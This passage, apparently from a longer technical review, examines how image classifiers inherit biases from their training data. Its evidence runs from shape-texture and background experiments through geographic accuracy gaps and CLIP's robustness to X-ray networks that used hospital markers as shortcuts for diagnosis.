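| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| No crop smaller than 64% of the photograph | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
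| Alterations to more of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training for three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Architecture generally mattered less. Replacing convolution with a form of attention lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Among networks trained with ordinary labels, AlexNet scored 29.8% and ResNet-50 scored 21.9%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system ranged more widely, from 14.9% to 36.7%, but none gave shape answers most of the time.

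Hermann and colleagues rightly conclude that the data matter most, but "data" here largely means what engineers do to photographs, not where the photographs came from. If a company used the same small random crops to train its city and country networks, both would lean towards texture. By the definitions used so far, this part of the preference for texture is a built-in bias because it comes from the learning procedure.

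### Faults in the forced choice

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test. The "texture" in a conflict image often includes colour and pieces of outline. It also covers the background, so the texture's class takes up far more of the picture than the shape's class. The icons that participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

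The point about the background seems to be correct. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a test of 86 networks on conflict images with the texture removed from everything except the object. Although the networks themselves were unchanged, their shape scores rose substantially, by about as much as training on repainted images raises scores on the standard test.

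Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find further problems with the scoring. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Limiting the answers to 16 classes also changes the score. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the same networks named the shape in 20% of the same images and the texture in 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list.

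Many of the images are hard to make out. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore favor shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than making cues compete. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 classes. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a paw. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing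 from an alphabetical list of words.

The figures below are accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
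| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP's transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from the training recipe. Some of that difference may be superficial, because modern recipes often alter images in ways that resemble the test, such as blanking out squares.

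The paper's results support the original claim more than its title suggests. When texture was reduced, the standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. The network also lost more than people did in every other condition, so this doesn't prove that it depends especially on texture, but it doesn't rule that out either.

It is also unclear whether the alterations were equally severe. Shuffling 36 squares may simply destroy more of what identifies an object than smoothing its surface does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, then calculated J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

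$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

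This doesn't settle the matter, because Jiang and colleagues changed both the alterations and the way they measured their effects. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the blur removes more shape than the edge-preserving filter does, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may be a loss of shape. Their measurements also come from fixed regions of the picture. Warping moves parts of an object from one region to another, which could be measured as damage even when it has little effect on a network. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations and measurements they chose.

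The original claim holds in a narrower form than its usual summary. When shape and texture disagree, standard ImageNet convolutional networks classify by texture more often than people do, but they also represent shape. Hermann and colleagues attached simple decoders to AlexNet's convolutional layers and recovered the shape of conflict images 77.9% of the time, against 65.6% for the texture. The later layers discard some of the shape information.

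The size of the preference depends heavily on the scoring, so I would not rely much on any single percentage from the conflict test. The changes after retraining are more trustworthy, because both networks were tested on the same images under the same rules. Kim and colleagues warn that a shape score can rise just because a network has become worse at recognising texture. That does not fully explain the increase in Hermann and colleagues' experiment, where shape answers more than tripled.

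Some evidence suggests that the subject of the training images matters too. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images, using the same standard recipe. The networks depended most on local shape in the photographs, relied more on colour in the medical images and were most sensitive to texture in the satellite images. However, the researchers tested each network on the kind of image it was trained on, and colour may help any network classify stained tissue, whatever its training.

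### Swapping the background

Experiments with backgrounds are closer to the comparison between city and country. A classifier trained mostly on photos of buses on roads may rely on the road to identify a bus, and an experimenter can test this by pasting the bus into a photo of a field.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used a segmentation program to cut out objects from nine broad ImageNet classes, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, and pasted each onto a background from another photograph. A pasted object's rough edges could confuse a network by themselves, so the fair comparison is between two pasted versions, one with a background from the object's own class and one with a background from a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had an accuracy of 82.3% with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The same architecture trained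 only on the nine classes scored 89.9% and 75.6%.

Across all the networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested two suspected reasons for the smaller gap, more classes and more images, but neither made much difference. The worst cases were much worse than the average, and for 87.5% of the objects they could find at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's.

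They also trained networks on equal-sized sets of the pasted images. In one set, every object had a background from the next class on the list, so each class always appeared in another's surroundings.

| Backgrounds in training | Tested with the object's own class | Tested with random classes | Tested with the next class on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's own class | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |
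| Random classes | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Next class on the list | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% |

Of all the biases tested with these images, dependence on background has the clearest link to the training environment. Changing which surroundings went with which objects made this dependence disappear or change direction, while the objects, labels, architecture and tests stayed the same. The table gives a single figure for each combination and doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs, but random starting weights are unlikely to explain swings of more than 20 points that follow the training set so closely.

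The scoring is also less of a concern than in the conflict test, because every image has one correct answer and wrong answers are included in the score. But relying on background isn't always a fault. The network trained on random backgrounds scored 73.2% on unaltered photographs, while one trained on unaltered photographs scored 86.0%. People use context too, especially when an object is blurred.

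These tests combine familiar objects and familiar backgrounds in unfamiliar ways. They can't show whether the same bias would affect how a line drawing is classified, or whether the background changes how the network represents the object or only adds evidence for another label. Pasted pictures also can't show how well classifiers recognize real animals in unusual places, which requires photographs from the wild. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance. It also uses objects on plain black, plain white or noisy backgrounds as controls, to isolate what the object contributes.

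### Training on the wrong kind of noise

Images vary with the camera as well as the place, and a cheap camera or poor lighting adds noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained separate copies of a ResNet-50, each on images with a different distortion. Each copy beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on.

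The skill hardly transferred to other types of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one was about 6% accurate on the other, close to chance. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight kinds of image at once, leaving out one type of noise. These networks were 11% to 14% accurate on the missing type, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

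The training images clearly affected which distortions a network could handle, but the better evidence of a bias is that the mistakes favoured a few classes. ResNet-152, trained on ordinary ImageNet, labelled almost everything "bottle" under strong uniform noise, and favoured "dog" or "bird" under a distortion that scrambles the positions of light and dark. How often these classes appeared in training didn't fully explain the pattern, so a simple Bayesian account, in which a network defaults to the most common label, isn't enough.

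Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed these errors in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry in Human and Machine Vision*. If an observer labels 12% of cat images as dogs and 2% of dog images as cats, the confusion has a direction, and the difference between the two rates is 0.10. Across the 120 pairs formed by the 16 classes, breadth is the share of pairs with any difference, and strength is the average difference among those pairs.

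| Observer | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks specialised in one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People's confusions were slight and spread over about 85 pairs, while the networks' were more than three times as strong and covered fewer pairs. Training on one distortion or a mixture of noise made the networks' confusions weaker than people's, but they were still less widely spread. Another group of networks trained on distorted images remained more lopsided than people.

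Caglar and colleagues interpret the human pattern as a sign of graded similarity between classes, but I am less sure. The specialised and mixed-noise networks were more accurate than people, and an observer who makes fewer mistakes has less room for strong differences. The breadth measure includes even the smallest difference, so a few hurried clicks on the wrong icon would make people's errors look broader. Caglar and colleagues did find low strength in every individual observer, so pooling different people's answers doesn't explain the low strength.

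Training on distortions clearly changed the strength of the confusions, but it is harder to tell what caused their narrow spread. That spread also appeared in 15 newer systems, including vision transformers, so convolution can't be the only cause. It could come from something the systems' training photographs share, from the way networks learn, or from the scoring, which records only a network's top choice.

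## Photographs from new places, cameras and populations

Most of the pictures a classifier receives in use are ordinary photographs from a new street, camera or country, so they are the most realistic test of whether it carries over biases from its training environment. But the results are hard to interpret because the place, camera, objects and difficulty of the pictures usually change together.

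### Guessing where a picture came from

A network can learn a bias peculiar to one collection of photographs only if that collection differs from others. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve collections to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time on new images, compared with 8% for guessing. With only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

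Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three large web collections: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider internet. A modern convolutional network correctly identified which collection a new picture came from 84.7% of the time. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection, and the network could not tell which sample a new picture came from.

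It is less clear which cues the network used. Liu and He blurred, recoloured and shrank the pictures, and accuracy was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels, so they think the network was using more than superficial traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The three collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing them all to match leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. When they gave meaningless 100-pixel textures to three networks trained on the task, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp, where pictures of that size are common.

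Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the real pictures by content, using the activations of DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, where chance is 33%, and Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections barely differ in content. That seems too strong, because automatic grouping finds the largest divisions among the pictures, which may be between people and products instead of between collections. A simple readout trained on the same activations identified the collection 66.9% of the time, although DINOv2's training discourages sensitivity to picture size. The collections probably differ in both picture size and content.

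Neither explanation implies that a classifier will make mistakes. If every country photograph had a tiny date stamp in the corner, a network could use the stamp to separate city from country photographs perfectly, but a bus classifier could ignore it. In Ben-David and colleagues' theory, the stamp could increase the divergence between the two environments, which would raise the upper limit on the error without making any particular error more likely.

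### Home and away

Torralba and Efros also tested whether a picture's origin matters for recognising what is in it. They trained a car classifier on each of six collections, using the same number of pictures from each, and tested every classifier on all six. The table gives the results for ImageNet and SUN09, a collection of whole scenes. The scores are average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one.

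| Trained on | Tested on SUN09 | Tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 14.6% |
| ImageNet | 11.4% | 57.4% |

The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 46 points lower on SUN09 than on ImageNet. The classifier trained on SUN09 scored only 28.2% on SUN09, so 29 of those points reflect how hard the SUN09 pictures are. The other 17 come from training on ImageNet instead of SUN09. The SUN09 classifier lost only 14 points when tested on ImageNet, but it scored 43 points below the classifier trained there.

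A classifier can score higher on unfamiliar collections than on the one it was trained on. One trained to find people in ImageNet pictures scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other five collections, two of which contain very easy pictures. Classifiers trained on other collections averaged 13.1% on ImageNet.

These classifiers relied on hand-designed features and predate modern networks. Liu and He also compared training and testing on the same collection with training on a different one, using modern networks trained without object labels and six large collections. On each collection, the network trained on it had the lowest penalty. The disadvantage of training on a different collection was tiny between LAION and DataComp, which both draw on the same archive of web pages, and much larger between LAION and YFCC.

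Most tests of real shifts lack such a comparison.

### Cameras at new sites

Ecologists monitor wildlife with large numbers of camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. Nobody frames each picture. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 of these pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on pictures from ten sites, and tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine new sites.

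| What the classifier received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped animal, counting a sequence as correct if any frame was | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Beery and colleagues removed several possible explanations. All the sites are in one region and have similar animals, and the familiar and new sites had a similar overall mix of species. They chose the new sites at random, which makes those sites less likely to be systematically harder, though nine sites could still be harder by chance.

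The shift to new sites still changes the background together with the lighting, the vegetation, the camera model and angle, and how close the animals come. Cropping removes most of the background and also removes the need to locate the animal. It cut the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11. This suggests that the surroundings caused a good deal of the difficulty, but not all of it, since the error still more than doubled at the new sites even with cropping.

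A classifier could plausibly learn to link places with species. Each site has its own mix of animals, so if one camera mostly photographs coyotes, the bushes in its view become a good predictor of "coyote". This would be the kind of shortcut Xiao and colleagues created by pasting objects onto chosen backgrounds. However, the familiar sites may also have been unusually easy, because the same individual animals could have walked past the same camera on both training and test days.

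Koh and colleagues included a larger version of this test in *WILDS*, with 182 species. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports that the training pictures come from 243 cameras and the final test pictures from 48 others. The proportions of each species vary from camera to camera, as do colour, light, angle and vegetation. Koh and colleagues score classifiers with a measure that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, because ecologists most need accurate counts of endangered animals. A classifier could therefore score worse at a new site partly because it has hardly seen the rare animals there.

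The satellite test deliberately combines changes in time and region. Classifiers learn to identify buildings and land uses from pictures taken before 2013, then label pictures from 2016 onwards. Their score is their accuracy in the region of the world where they perform worst. A low score could come from new construction, the small number of African training pictures, or both.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute classifiers' severe failures in new parts of the world partly to species that were absent from training. A classifier with no label for zebras will misclassify every zebra, so those errors are not evidence of how it processes images.

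### Chairs on their backs

ImageNet's photographs mostly show objects the usual way up and in the usual rooms. To counter this, a team led by Andrei Barbu paid people to photograph household objects at home with a phone app, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. The resulting dataset, ObjectNet, has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the best networks of the time did about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

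In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Ali Borji objected that many of the pictures show several objects. If a teapot is standing on a chair and the official label is "chair", a classifier that answers "teapot" is marked wrong even though it has recognised an object correctly. Borji therefore drew boxes around the labelled objects and gave networks only the contents. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that this recovered much of the lost accuracy, and attributes the recovery to removing misleading backgrounds. But cropping removes both the background and the competing objects, so the recovery can't show which of them had lowered accuracy.

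ObjectNet mixes unusual rotations with unusual rooms, clutter and phone cameras, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tests people and networks on computer-generated objects with no background, each shown upright and rotated. Any difference in performance between the two versions must come from the rotation. The experimenters selected half of the rotated pictures because a network called EfficientNet had failed on them. This would exaggerate the difficulty for EfficientNet and similar networks, so they also analyse the other half separately.

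Such a test can show that a network depends on the usual orientation of a chair. Showing that the training photographs caused this dependence would also require a second network, trained on chairs in every orientation.

### Soap in Nepal

Five commercial image-recognition services labelled a bar of soap in a photograph from a Nepalese home as food. The picture comes from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries, which also records each family's monthly spending, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested those services and one publicly documented network on 117 classes of object. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the object.

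Average accuracy was about 10% lower on photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on those from homes with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was about 15 percentage points lower on photographs from Somalia and Burkina Faso than on those from the United States.

DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes of the gap, both in the training data. Large photographic collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers usually found the pictures by searching for English words. A Flickr search for "wedding" in Hindi returns visibly different pictures from the same search in English. If so, the gap would come from the training environment. For example, a classifier that had seen thousands of bottles of liquid soap and very few bars might fail to recognise a bar as soap.

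But some of the gap may come from the test. Dollar Street sometimes labels things by what they are for, so in poorer homes "refrigerator" can mean the pots that keep food cool, and a network that answers "pot" has recognised the object correctly. Poorer homes might also be darker or more crowded, which would make their contents harder for any network to recognise. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) uses people's descriptions of the pictures to break down the differences between low-income and high-income homes. Floors differ most in texture, pose and pattern, and kitchen sinks in shape, pose and background. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and their effects may vary by object.

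In *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) controlled the photography more tightly. They paid more than 4,500 people in six regions to photograph 40 kinds of object. Each object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and to fill at least a quarter of the picture. The table compares CLIP with a classifier trained on matching classes from ImageNet.

| Region | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
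| Europe | 69.9% | 85.8% |
| Americas (Central and South) | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% |

CLIP did much better in every region, but the gap between Europe and Africa stayed at about 7 points. Regional gaps also varied widely between objects. CLIP recognised 88% of fences from Europe but 60% from Africa, and 95% of stoves from the Americas but 67% from East Asia. For 21 of the 40 objects, the regional differences were statistically significant even after Ramaswamy and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

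Poor lighting is unlikely to explain accuracy gaps between regions when all the pictures met the same rules, so either the objects look different from those in training or some regions' objects are harder to recognise. Retraining gives some evidence for the first explanation. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added GeoDE pictures to ImageNet's for training, accuracy rose by 20.9% on other GeoDE pictures and by 9.0% on Dollar Street. Part of the GeoDE gain could come from learning that dataset's style of photograph, since a simple classifier could tell GeoDE from Dollar Street 96% of the time, but the Dollar Street gain is harder to explain that way.

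Another experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues suggests that geography is only part of what makes a collection distinctive. GeoDE and Dollar Street both cover much of the world, yet a classifier needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to be as accurate on Dollar Street as one trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures. When the test pictures came from GeoDE, all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures were not enough to match 250 from GeoDE. The researchers take this as a sign that GeoDE's pictures are more valuable. The results also mean that, in both directions, matching the accuracy of training on the test collection took at least twelve times as many pictures from the other collection.

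### Accuracy on the line

The tests described so far compare one or a few networks at a time. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 networks and plotted each one's accuracy in a new setting against its accuracy in the training setting. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The line fits best when the accuracies are rescaled to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, because going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%.

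The linear fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.996) for 219 networks tested on ImageNet-V2, a set of pictures that researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. It was also very close for the WILDS satellite pictures (0.984). For the camera traps, networks first trained on ImageNet fit one line fairly closely (0.88), while those trained from scratch fit a different line less closely (0.54). Changing a network's size, settings, length of training or number of training pictures moved it along the line but rarely off it.

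Effective robustness is the distance above this line. It measures how much better a network does in a new setting than its accuracy at home would predict:

$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{new}} - \beta(A_{\text{home}})$$

Here β is the line fitted to ordinary networks. Suppose that city-trained networks that score 70% on city pictures score 50% on country pictures, and that the line has a slope of 1 after rescaling. Then

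$$\beta(A) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(A) - 0.524\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A network that scores 90% in the city should score 78% in the country, and one that scores 80% should score 62%. If the first network does score 78%, it is the better choice for farmers but has no effective robustness. If the second scores 72%, its effective robustness is 10 points, even though it makes more mistakes in both places.

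These lines are hard to explain by built-in biases alone. On small photographs, even methods that look up the most similar training picture fell on the same line as deep networks, and such different designs are unlikely to share all their built-in biases. But a shared line doesn't prove that the networks share a learned bias, because they would also all lose accuracy if the new pictures were harder. Networks on the same line can also make different mistakes, since two that each score 62% in the country could be wrong about different tractors.

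D'Amour and colleagues' warning about underspecification still applies to some shifts. Networks that were 95% accurate on tissue slides like those in their training data ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on slides from a new hospital.

### CLIP and the drawings

CLIP was the most striking exception to the line for ImageNet. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. On drawings and other unusual pictures, it did far better than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. It might have learned to generalise beyond its training environment, or the web pictures it was trained on might have covered so many environments that little in the tests was new.

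Training and test sets can overlap. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near-copies of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. LAION-400M, a web collection often used to train CLIP, contained near-copies of 3.1% of the drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the drawings that had a near-copy in its training data and 35% of those without a close match.

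To remove the advantage, they found each test drawing's nearest neighbour in ImageNet and deleted every web picture that resembled the drawing more closely than that neighbour did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures. CLIP trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the drawings, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy, 68.3%, would score about 14% on them, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's effective robustness. Doing the same for ObjectNet lowered CLIP's score there from 44.0% to 43.7%.

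But deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats, and a network can learn from those what sketches look like. A 2024 study by an overlapping team, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions had survived a similar deletion. The team therefore tried to remove the whole style from the training data. They trained copies of CLIP on 57 million pictures each and tested them on sets from which they had removed pictures in the wrong style.

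| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

This largely settles the dispute for drawings. CLIP had to be trained on renditions to classify them well, and the number of pictures, the architecture and the learning procedure were the same in each row. Training on photographs alone helped it classify drawings, but much less than its reputation suggested.

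On ObjectNet and two other sets of difficult photographs, however, the copy trained without renditions kept all of CLIP's effective robustness, so that robustness didn't come from drawings. It may have come from the variety of homes, cameras and angles in the 57 million web photographs that remained in the training data. Deleting ObjectNet's closest matches removed only 266,025 pictures, so ordinary snapshots of messy rooms remained, just as sketches of cats had in the earlier experiment.

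Effective robustness also depends on which dataset is used as the baseline. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet's training images to CLIP's in the 2023 study, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.1% to 68.7%, while its ObjectNet accuracy fell from 44.8% to 44.0%. By the formula, CLIP had become considerably less robust, even though its ObjectNet accuracy had barely changed. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness may simply reflect that it hadn't learned ImageNet's peculiarities.

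These scores for camera traps, ObjectNet, household objects and drawings come from studies published between 2018 and 2024, and newer, larger models are probably more accurate on most of these tests. The gaps are worth checking separately, because CLIP's higher accuracy on GeoDE came with the same difference between Europe and Africa. Researchers still treat the move between regions as an unsolved problem. *WildIng* (2026), on wildlife recognition across continents, uses Beery and colleagues' American pictures alongside pictures from the African savanna. The two sets differ in species, landscapes and probably cameras.

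A model trained on web data may also score well because the test pictures were in its training data. ObjectNet's licence is meant to prevent this. It forbids using the pictures to tune a model and requires anyone who posts one online to leave a red border around it.

### Finding the bias behind a lower score

In a few cases, changing the training pictures has pointed to a particular learned habit. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* describes one such case, in which the training pictures already included photographs and several artistic styles. Adding sketches of some classes slightly lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches of the others, from 30.1% to 28.1%, when it should have raised it.

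A possible reason is that the network had learned to expect only certain classes in sketches. If all its training sketches showed cats or chairs, for example, it would tend to label any sketch "cat" or "chair". To test this, the researchers replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, as one would expect if the network had learned to associate sketches with certain classes, although the new sketches came from a different collection, which may have helped in other ways. A drop in accuracy alone would have suggested only that sketches were difficult.

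The cause of the gap between CLIP's results on European and African fences is still unknown. CLIP may have learned to expect certain materials, certain gardens behind the fence or a certain viewing angle, or African fences may be harder to tell from walls. Researchers could adapt the comparison of city and country networks by training one set of networks on web photographs from Europe and another on web photographs from Africa, then testing both on GeoDE. Flickr records the location of some of its pictures, so they could be sorted by continent.

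If each set of networks did better on fences from its own continent, the training environment would explain at least part of the gap. To find out which expectation the networks had learned, the researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by giving a European fence the texture of an African one without changing its shape or the garden behind it.

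## Systems in use and attempts to reduce the bias

In a few cases, researchers have found out why a classifier does worse at a new hospital than at the one that supplied its training images. In two of the best-known cases, both involving chest X-rays, networks used signs of the hospital instead of signs of disease. Researchers built those networks for study, so no patient depended on them. In a third case, nurses in Thailand were using a system to screen patients' eyes, and its problems had a different cause.

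### X-rays that identify the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays to train and test models that detect pneumonia. The X-rays came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

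The higher figure was misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did better on the mixture than on either part. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH's. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If p is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and q is the share of the remaining images that do, then

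$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

Here p is about 0.92 and q about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a program of this kind.

A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But hiding the tokens would not have concealed the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

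This showed only that a network could use the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether the pneumonia networks did so, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
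|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned the shortcut, but weaker evidence that it hurt their performance elsewhere, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the original comparison, the network trained on both sources did better in Indiana than the networks trained on one source, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The clearest harm was that the shortcut inflated the developers' estimate of how well their network worked.

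The problem can also occur within one hospital. Another network distinguished X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### Side markers and shoulders

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

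The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested some explanations other than bias. The networks' complexity did not seem to be the cause, because simpler networks lost just as much. The positive cases from Spain might also have been harder to detect, since many patients with a positive laboratory test have little visible lung damage, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

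They then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, which moved the network's predictions towards the class each marker had come from. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the picture, a position more typical of positive images, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Like Xiao and colleagues' pasted backgrounds, these edits change one cue without changing the diagnosis, so they are better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in performance.

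DeGrave and colleagues also found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and that this difference was the same in both datasets. A network could use positioning as a shortcut and still do well in Valencia. A good score at a second hospital therefore doesn't prove that a network bases its predictions on the lungs.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

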